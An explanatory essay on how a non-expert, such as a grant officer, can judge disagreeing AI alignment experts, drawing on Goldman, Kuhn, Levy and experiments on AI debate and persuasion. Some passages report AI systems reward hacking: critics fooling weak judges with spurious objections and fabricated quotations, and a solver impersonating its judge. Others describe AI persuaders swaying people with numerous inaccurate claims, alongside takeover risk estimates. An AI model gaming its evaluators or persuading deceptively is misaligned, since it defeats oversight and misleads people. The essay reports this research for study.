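# Recognizing genuine expertise in fields without agreed standards of success

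## Why experts are hard to identify when a field disagrees about progress

People who know little about a subject often have to rely on experts, so they have to work out who the experts are. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises this problem when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In most fields, outsiders can judge experts well enough by their results, such as whether a patient recovers or a bridge stays up. This is much harder when a field's own specialists disagree about what a good result would be. AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, is one such field.

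Suppose a foundation has money for one AI alignment grant and two applicants. One works on interpretability, trying to find out which internal parts of trained neural networks produce which behaviour. The other is a theorist who proves theorems about idealised agents, hoping to learn how any sufficiently capable system would act. Both have many papers and colleagues who admire their work. The interpretability researcher thinks the theorems are about objects nobody will build, and that the theorist has made no progress on alignment. The theorist thinks interpretability isn't progress on alignment either, because understanding the internals of today's models will be useless for systems much smarter than their makers. The grant officer knows some statistics but no machine learning, and she has to decide how far to believe each of them.

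Even brilliant people face this difficulty. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute although he is no expert and does not really know how much he ought to worry. Climate change had always been his "anxiety of choice", but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI than about the climate.

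### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An objective expert holds many more true beliefs about a subject, or far fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because most people may be poorly informed, an expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs, though Goldman concedes that this threshold is vague. An expert also needs the skill to apply this knowledge to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an objective expert, rightly or wrongly.

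Goldman divides a field's questions into primary and secondary. Primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as whether a given training method will keep an AI honest once it is more capable than its supervisors. Secondary questions are about the state of the debate, meaning what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers think of them. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. An expert in the weak sense may know only about the secondary questions and be thoroughly wrong about the primary ones.

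The distinction matters for the grant officer. She could find out whether her applicants are weak experts, for example by having each explain the other's position and asking the other whether the explanation was fair. But she is paying for strong expertise, and at most one of them is right on the question that divides them. A young field may also have no strong experts yet by Goldman's threshold, a possibility that people inside the field seldom consider.

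Choosing between the applicants is an example of Goldman's novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether a person without the relevant knowledge can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other, and on what basis. A fellow specialist can compare a rival's claims with her own views, but a novice has no views on the matter, or none she feels justified in relying on. Goldman compares her to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can ask whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. To find out whether novices can assess intellectual experts in a similar way, Goldman examines five possible sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

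Goldman was arguing partly against John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman says a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good, but he does not claim that she always will.

### From aeroplanes to cognitive islands

How easily an outsider can identify experts depends heavily on the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of aeronautical engineering. He can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about a wing, but he can see that planes rarely fall down. That gives him grounds to trust the discipline as a whole, then its licences and peer review, and then the individual engineer. The order matters because a licence is good evidence of expertise only if there is evidence from outside the profession that the people who issue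 it are competent. Nguyen calls fields like this "obvious" because the average adult can interpret the result of some test of their success.

Particle physics is what he calls "subtle". It offers no such test, and a layperson looking at its papers cannot tell good work from bad. But nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs or a bomb goes off. The layperson trusts the engineers because of the reactor, and the physicists because the engineers do. (Philosophers call this kind of chain indirect calibration.)

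A field with neither a test of expertise nor a link to other fields is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. Someone with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on the conclusions of jazz critics. Worse, people whose judgement is slightly off tend to choose advisers who are off in the same direction. Nguyen leaves open whether any perfect islands exist. He uses "cognitive swamp" for fields whose tests and links exist but are so obscure that outsiders can hardly use them, such as high finance before the mortgage crash.

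AI alignment seems only partly open to outside judgment. Anyone can see whether a chatbot follows an instruction, and much of the research uses ordinary machine learning, which has plenty of results that outsiders can read. But nobody can yet observe what worries the researchers most, which is how systems far more capable than their supervisors will behave. Alignment experts therefore have no track record comparable to the century of flight that supports aeronautical engineers' claims to expertise.

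### Fields before a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described an earlier version of this problem in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a mature science, he argued, practitioners work within a paradigm, a shared achievement from which they learn what the problems are and what a solution looks like. Optics had no paradigm before Newton. Some writers held that light consists of particles coming off objects, some that it is a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and some that the eye sends something out. Each school gave most weight to the observations its theory explained best and left the difficult ones for later. Since no writer could take a common body of belief for granted, each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and choose his own experiments.

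Kuhn admitted in his preface that he had drawn too sharp a line between the periods before and after a paradigm, because each of the early schools had something much like a paradigm of its own. People within a school may know perfectly well who does good work there, but they have no common standard for judging the work of another school. This helps explain why outsiders have trouble identifying the field's experts.

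Many alignment researchers call their own field preparadigmatic. One reason, which did not apply to optics, is that rival approaches to alignment often differ most in their predictions about systems that do not exist yet. In an ordinary science, researchers can eventually test conflicting predictions by experiment. Alignment researchers instead argue about how much they can learn from the systems they have. Their views range from treating success in aligning today's models as good evidence about later models to treating it as almost no evidence. A researcher's position on this question largely determines which colleagues she thinks are making progress.

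A sensible objection to the label is that alignment differs from the fields Kuhn studied. He drew his account from historical cases, mostly in physics, where people wanted to understand something and could disagree about what understanding it would mean. Alignment researchers want to build a particular thing, a very capable AI that is safe and does what people intend. They agree about that goal far more than Kuhn's schools agreed about theirs, but disagree about how to achieve it. On this view, a large engineering project such as the Apollo programme would be a better comparison.

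This seems right as a point about the history of science, but it helps the grant officer less than one might hope. Apollo's engineers agreed on how to tell whether they were getting closer to the Moon. They could, for example, run a rocket engine on a test stand and see whether it exploded. Alignment researchers also share a goal, but they still disagree about whether a given result is progress towards it.

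### How deep the disagreement goes

Survey evidence on this is limited. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that its users can switch off if it misbehaves. People in the other expect advanced AIs to act as agents and develop a drive towards self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.93.

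Field's survey provides little evidence about alignment specialists in particular. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth of them answered. Only some 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship. Their average scores are all whole numbers of sevenths, so those figures probably come from just seven people. The survey is more useful as evidence of a dispute over who counts as an expert. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and 63% of respondents had at most heard of it. A safety researcher could fairly say that these people are not experts on the risk. Those respondents could reply that the safety researchers knew less about ordinary machine learning, which Field also found.

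CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* reports 2026 polls of 14 named researchers and writers, and then of a wider online community, on a list of contested statements. (CaML, or Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, is a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings.) In the wider community, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel of 14 was close to evenly split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. If the statement is true, those tools will fail when people most need them, and the theorist in the example above has a point. Another poll asked whether research on "s-risks", the danger that AI leads to suffering on an enormous scale, was on track. One respondent answered that this "depends a lot on how good progress is defined". CaML warns that its panel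 probably cares more about animals and s-risks than alignment researchers in general do.

Some evidence points towards agreement. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to score areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages. Practical work ranked above theory, and six of the ten highest-ranking areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, few specialists rated each area, with nine rating the monitoring of AI agents and four rating evaluations of hacking ability. The formula also favours tractable work. A theoretical problem with the highest possible importance, 5, and a tractability of 2 would score 10, while evaluations of hacking ability scored 19.13. A theorist would object that this leads a field to work on what it can do instead of what it needs. AE Studio's earlier *Key takeaways from our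 alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current work was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

Estimates of the danger vary even more. Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, helped to invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his three-year estimate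 is close to 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps.

Other well-known researchers have given very different numbers. Field cites Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, for the view that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for an estimate of 99%. Both had taken these positions by early 2025, so neither was answering Christiano. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, as saying that he would tell governments 10% over twenty years but actually thinks the figure is more than 50%.

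Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Some estimate the chance of a takeover and others the chance of extinction, they consider different time spans, and several of the figures are conditional. People also tend to drop the conditions and dates when they repeat a number. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives what appears to be the same 50% but leaves out the three years. Still, LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree even if they used the same definitions, and a novice who simply believed a famous computer scientist could end up with almost any probability between zero and one.

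Here the disagreement about risk is close to a disagreement about what counts as progress. Christiano told Patel that better grading of AI systems' work will help for the next few generations of models, that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution. Bensinger and colleagues argue that the way to avert catastrophe is a sufficiently aggressive policy response. Christiano would consider a paper on better grading a modest advance, while someone who accepts the institute's argument could see no advance in it.

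Standards also change within a single school. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into components and describing how those interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team could measure progress by experiment. Neither team called its earlier work worthless, and several of Lindsey's reasons concern new needs, such as investigating why models have misbehaved and catching reasoning that they no longer write down. But an outsider who ranked interpretability researchers in 2024 by how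 completely they could take a network apart would have used a standard that two of the leading teams have since set aside.

### Which parts of the work anyone can check

Laboratories plan to hand a growing share of alignment research to AI systems. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Under this plan, people would have to judge an AI's alignment research by standards that human researchers do not agree on.

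Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, sort research tasks by how well people can check them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People recognise pictures of buses without trouble, though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. The worrying fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

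AI alignment researchers cannot safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. Instead they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or smaller models with deliberately planted faults, and judge how well the results apply to the powerful AI. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same hidden mistake. Physicists have made errors of judgement just as large. In the nineteenth century they widely accepted a light-carrying aether, which they gave up because of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have that time, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to use a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

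The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between empirical alignment research, which experiments can check, and conceptual alignment research, which neither experiments nor formal proof can readily check. An argument about what a superintelligent system would want is conceptual. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because an empirical project usually contains fuzzy steps. Other people can run the interpretability researcher's code and repeat her measurements, but they need judgement to decide whether the pattern she has found inside a model amounts to honesty, and whether it would still be there in a far more capable model. The theorist's proofs are crisp, but his claim that real AI systems will resemble the agents in his theorems is conceptual. The grant officer could hire a programmer and a mathematician to check the crisp parts, and she might well learn that both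 applicants are very good at them, but she would still not know which of the two is making progress on alignment.

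## What a non-expert can learn from experts' arguments

The grant officer could ask both applicants to make their case and see who argues better. Arguments are the first of Goldman's five sources of evidence, but he is cautious about them because a novice cannot check most of what an expert says. He calls the statements she cannot check esoteric. Exoteric statements lie outside the field's special knowledge, so she may be able to check them herself. Some esoteric statements use technical language she does not understand, while others she can understand but still not check. For example, the grant officer can understand the claim "This model will deceive its operators once it is capable enough", but she has no way of finding out whether it is true.

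### Judging the argument or the arguer

If a novice can check an expert's premises and see that they strongly support the conclusion, she has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification for believing it. Novices can seldom do both. Even someone who could verify every premise would still have to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about.

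Indirect argumentative justification comes from watching how experts answer each other. Suppose the interpretability researcher has an apparent rebuttal to all the theorist's evidence, while the theorist never rebuts the researcher's. The grant officer can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but she can see that only one applicant keeps having answers. A plausible explanation is that this applicant knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this pattern dialectical superiority, by which he says he means more than debating skill. He treats it as a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one.

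The inference can go wrong in two places. One side may always have an answer because of something other than knowledge, such as practice in debating. And in a field divided into schools, the applicant who knows more may mainly know more about one school's work, which is little help if that school is mistaken.

### What an outsider can check in a real exchange

A recent disagreement among alignment researchers shows how much of an argument an outsider can follow. They disagree about debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue before a less capable judge, who decides which is right. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that AIs trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

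Two groups tried such training on mathematics problems in 2026, with one AI solving each problem, another criticising the solution and a weaker AI judging. Wells and colleagues reported that the solver became more accurate but that the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues were more encouraging in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reporting that debate made the AI less likely to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes ("reward hacking") than training a solver alone did. They think the results differ because the other group's model could already solve most of its problems, so that group handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Their own problems were harder and left the model something to learn.

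The grant officer could look up whether the limit was 768 tokens and confirm that both groups used problems with known answers. She knows enough statistics to follow how each group measured the judge's accuracy. She could also find that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge evidence against their own side. In early runs without a word limit, their critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and they think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation by default unless developers restrict the players.

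But although she understands the claim that the easier problems explain the other group's result, she could not check it without running the experiments again. She also could not tell how much mathematics problems reveal about supervising an AI far more capable than people, and Kenton and colleagues are unsure too.

The indirect evidence is weak too. Kenton and colleagues rebutted Wells and colleagues, whose paper contains no reply because it came out first. An unanswered rebuttal suggests ignorance only if the other side had a fair chance to answer. The admission about word limits is probably more useful to the grant officer, since people who volunteer the weak point in their own result give her some reason to believe the rest. But it is better evidence of their honesty than of their expertise.

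### When polish is for sale

Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign of expertise. Someone who answers an objection at once has probably met it before, but a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the time of the sophists and still is in adversarial courts. In such a market, people without the knowledge will pay to learn a convincing manner.

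In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) goes further and argues that philosophers should give up trying to solve the problem. He says a novice can use dialectical superiority to spot people who barely know a subject or cannot argue. But lasting disputes tend to have capable speakers on both sides, and a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who is not good at debating. A novice cannot tell a sound rebuttal from one that merely seems sound without the expertise she lacks. Levy compares her to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgement on questions in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable outside their own field, and the novice is at least as badly placed.

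Levy accepts that people use criteria like Goldman's, but he thinks they use them only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities trusts the scientists those universities endorse, and a climate sceptic reasons in the same way from different sources. So checking credentials or arguments more carefully won't help a person who started by trusting the wrong people. Levy would rather improve people's surroundings, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

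One reply draws on Levy's own footnotes, where he grants that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch, because the person deciding can build on what the experts agree about. The grant officer could therefore ask her applicants which results they would both accept as evidence and concentrate on those. Levy's advice to trust well also suits his main examples, climate change and Covid-19, better than it suits alignment. Climate science has a large mainstream that a sensible person can trust, but the grant officer's field has nothing comparable.

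None of this refutes Levy, since the grant officer may have no good way to choose. But whether listening to arguments makes novices more accurate is partly an empirical question, and researchers have recently studied it with AI systems making the arguments.

### AI systems as persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points more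 than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Two follow-up tests suggest why. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but the coaching made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. When the researchers instead limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AI had averaged 294 words a message and about 37 checkable factual claims a conversation. The limits reduced the number of claims to about 12.

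This matters for the grant officer because participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, even though slowing it down did not change what it knew. They were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

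The AI was also better at persuading people to donate. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The effects on opinion mostly wore off within five to ten months, but a grant officer would have made her decision long before then.

Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they did not test dialectical superiority, but they do show how an AI could appear to have it. A human opponent who faces 37 claims in a quarter of an hour will leave many unanswered for lack of time, however much she knows. An AI that can respond at length to any objection in under a second will seldom leave one unanswered, whether or not its responses are good. Goldman's inference holds only if knowledge best explains the difference between the two sides,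 and here speed would explain it at least as well.

Training can also make a model more persuasive without making it more knowledgeable, even when no one intends this. When Kenton and colleagues trained their solver without a critic, it learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver was rewarded for seeming correct, much as experts are in the market for demeanour that Brewer described. Training against human reviewers might likewise favour errors that the reviewers miss.

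### Judges who watch two AIs argue

Debate experiments remove much of this unfairness by using two copies of the same AI and limiting the length of their arguments. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the exchange and chooses between two answers. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer only half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023.

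The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which judges answered comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could read. Two newer studies used questions closer to ordinary public disagreements. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 to judge claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The table gives the human judges' accuracy.

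| Questions | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories (2024) | 88% (60% unaided) | 78% (60% unaided) |
| Covid-19 claims (2025) | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Little-known developments (2026) | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

Debate did better each time, which is some evidence against Levy's pessimism, but the size of the benefit is harder to judge. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked genuine quotations from the story, and told judges to trust only those. Judges could therefore partly check what the story said, which would otherwise have been esoteric in Goldman's terms. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text to quote from, and their judges' final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Their debate group also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so the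 nine-point gap between the final scores is a fairer measure of the benefit than the sixteen-point rise.

The single-adviser results are more worrying for everyday use. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, judges who began with the right answer and heard an adviser argue for the wrong one ended with the right answer only about half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. Grant applicants usually make their cases separately, so the grant officer would probably do better to have each applicant answer the other in writing, with equal space and time. She might also ask several colleagues to read the exchange and vote independently.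 When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%, whereas discussion among judges after the debate added nothing.

Experiments with AI judges suggest how debate helps. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them, and debate made no difference. Further rounds of rebuttal did not measurably improve the verdicts.

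If people are similar, debate helps mainly by pointing the listener to something she can check for herself. This is closer to direct justification than to Goldman's indirect kind, which relies on the rebuttals. Some evidence supports Goldman, since training with an extra rebuttal did help when Kenton and colleagues used a much weaker judge. But their critic also learned to fabricate quotations and write in capitals, and the weak judge often believed it.

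All these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed an answer key to score the judges. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect in fields without one, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to such fields. Judges in the human studies also had to decide which answer was right, while the grant officer wants to know which applicant is the better expert. When the speakers are two copies of the same AI, they have the same expertise, so picking the right answer does not identify a more knowledgeable speaker.

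In the three human studies, one of the two answers was also always correct, but the grant officer can't be sure that either expert is right. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, argued about whether the Earth dragged the aether along with it. A careful listener might have worked out which of them was the better physicist and still believed in the aether, because both sides wrongly assumed it existed.

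## Credentials, endorsements and declared interests

If the grant officer cannot choose between her applicants by listening to them, she can turn to the second and third of Goldman's five sources of evidence, which are how many researchers agree with each applicant and how third parties have rated the applicants' competence. Degrees and professional accreditations belong to the third source, but Goldman thinks they also come down to agreement. Established researchers certify a newcomer once they judge that he has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A doctorate is therefore an endorsement by the examiners, and it is no more reliable than their own grasp of the subject. The fourth source is evidence that an expert has something to gain from the answer.

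Judges are novices too, and American courts have long relied on agreement among experts. From 1923 to 1993 they judged scientific testimony by whether the expert's method was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended four criteria, which still include general acceptance and peer review.

### What one more endorsement is worth

Suppose the officer sends the theorist's latest paper to a reviewer who endorses 80% of sound work and 40% of unsound work. An endorsement is then twice as likely for a sound paper as for an unsound one. By Bayes's theorem, the officer should multiply her odds that the paper is sound by this factor of 2, called the likelihood ratio. If she first gave the paper a one in five chance of being sound, her odds were 1 to 4. After the endorsement they are 2 to 4, or a one in three chance.

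Four more endorsements from equally good, independent reviewers would each double the odds again, so all five together would raise her odds to 32 to 4, a probability of about 89%. Independence here means that, among sound papers, one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same is true among unsound ones. Independent reviewers will still tend to agree, because they are all responding to the same paper.

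Goldman works out what happens without this independence. If X and Y stand for endorsements by two reviewers, their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{sound})}{P(X \mid \text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{sound})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{unsound})}$$

If the second reviewer always copies the first, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so the second endorsement changes nothing. Five reviewers who copy the first leave the officer with the factor of 2 she already had. A reviewer who copies the first only 40% of the time, whether or not the paper is sound, also changes nothing, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

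The officer should also ask how many people an applicant approached. The reviewer in this example refuses to endorse 20% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones, so a refusal divides the odds that a paper is sound by 3. An applicant with an unsound paper who approaches ten such reviewers can expect about four endorsements. If he shows the officer only those four, they seem to multiply the odds by 16, but if she also knew about the six refusals, she would divide the odds by about 46.

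### Followers who choose whom to follow

Goldman illustrates dependence with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Similarly, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists against evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

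He treats a second researcher's agreement as some evidence, even if she isn't completely independent of the first, provided she might have noticed had the first been wrong. Perhaps she ran her own experiment or looked hard for objections to the first researcher's reasons. But he doubts that a novice can assume this, since two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. When the numbers on each side are fairly close, he thinks the novice will often have no good reason to side with the larger group.

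The philosopher David Coady thinks Goldman is too strict, and in *When experts disagree* (2006) he rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. He argues that even someone who simply adopts another person's view may have chosen well whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record believe her prediction, a stranger has more reason to believe it too. Those people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, which makes them what Coady calls meta-experts.

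How much such followers can add depends on how unsure the novice is about the person they follow. Suppose the officer thinks her reviewer is equally likely to be competent, with the 80% and 40% rates above, or useless, endorsing 60% of papers whatever their quality. His endorsement multiplies her odds by only 1.4. Now suppose someone who can recognise competent reviewers, and follows no others, endorses the paper on his word. This tells the officer that the reviewer is competent, which raises the factor to 2. Coady is right that the follower has added something. But more followers like this could not raise the factor above 2, because they know about the reviewer, not the paper.

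Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds Coady's reply persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that people are warming the planet, their choice of colleagues would be good evidence, because they know how to recognise competent work in their field. This helps the grant officer less, because in alignment it is in doubt whether people can recognise competent work, and rival schools may endorse only their own members.

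The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her view with a logic exam. A student stuck on a question sees that Anna has given one answer and Beth and Chad the other. All three are good at logic, but Chad copied Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement adds some support if he first checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. Someone who would copy anybody is not Beth's equal as a thinker, so we can discount his opinion without a special rule about dependence.

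Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions have in effect consulted a single method. Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the first. This also explains what is right in Coady's example, since a stranger could not have been certain in advance that sensible people would trust the forecaster.

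### Interests that one expert has, and interests a whole field shares

If a novice has excellent evidence that one of two experts is biased, no such evidence about the other and nothing else to go on, Goldman says she should put more trust in the unbiased one. Interests can distort an expert's sincere opinions as well as lead to lies. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

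That gap does not prove that the companies' researchers were biased, because companies may have chosen to fund trials of the more promising drugs. But if company-funded studies seldom reach unfavourable conclusions even when a drug is poor, a favourable conclusion is weak evidence that the drug works. An unfavourable one deserves more attention because it went against the sponsor's interest.

An expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect, and Goldman considers it more important. A field may have excluded people whose viewpoint would have led them to notice certain evidence. Its members may also exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, or apply lax standards, because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition. Goldman concludes that novices will have difficulty detecting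 such bias, or judging the accusation when rival experts make it. Counting endorsements is then even riskier, because the endorsers share the bias.

The grant officer is judging such a field, since both her applicants benefit if funders believe that AI is dangerous and that research can make it safer. She can look for people with opposing interests. An AI company gains if the public thinks its models are safe, while a charity that campaigns against AI gains if the public is frightened. If the two accept the same experimental result, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two companies or two charities, though it still would not expose an assumption that both sides make.

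### Who certifies an AI system

An AI system has no doctorate, but its developer can point to its benchmark scores, to peer-reviewed papers the system has written, and to its system card, the developer's own report on its abilities and safety tests. A system card has the same weakness as a company-funded drug study. The developer chooses the tests, writes up the results and wants people to use the model, so unfavorable results in a system card are more credible than favorable ones.

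Independent organisations run some benchmarks, but developers often arrange their own tests. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, describe a system that proposes solutions to research problems. They report that it outperformed agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 by 5.9% and 5.1%. They built the system on the language model Qwen3.6-27B and also used Qwen3.6-27B to score all the proposals. Part of the reward in training also came from an AI judge's ratings, so the system may have learned to produce proposals that such judges rate highly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges can favour their own output, and say they checked their measures through cross-evaluation and human annotation.

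Peer review looks like a better credential because the developer does not control it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports a test of The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading conference. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

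Other systems have mostly been judged by AI reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where AI systems served as both authors and reviewers. *MLReplicate* (2026) sent papers from several automated research systems through the review process of another such conference, where three AI models judged each paper. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports two AI reviewers' ratings of its own system's papers, but no conference decided whether to accept them.

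| Papers | Reviewers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, conference workshop | People | 1 of 3 |
| Agents4Science 2025 | AI systems | 48 of 253 (19%) |
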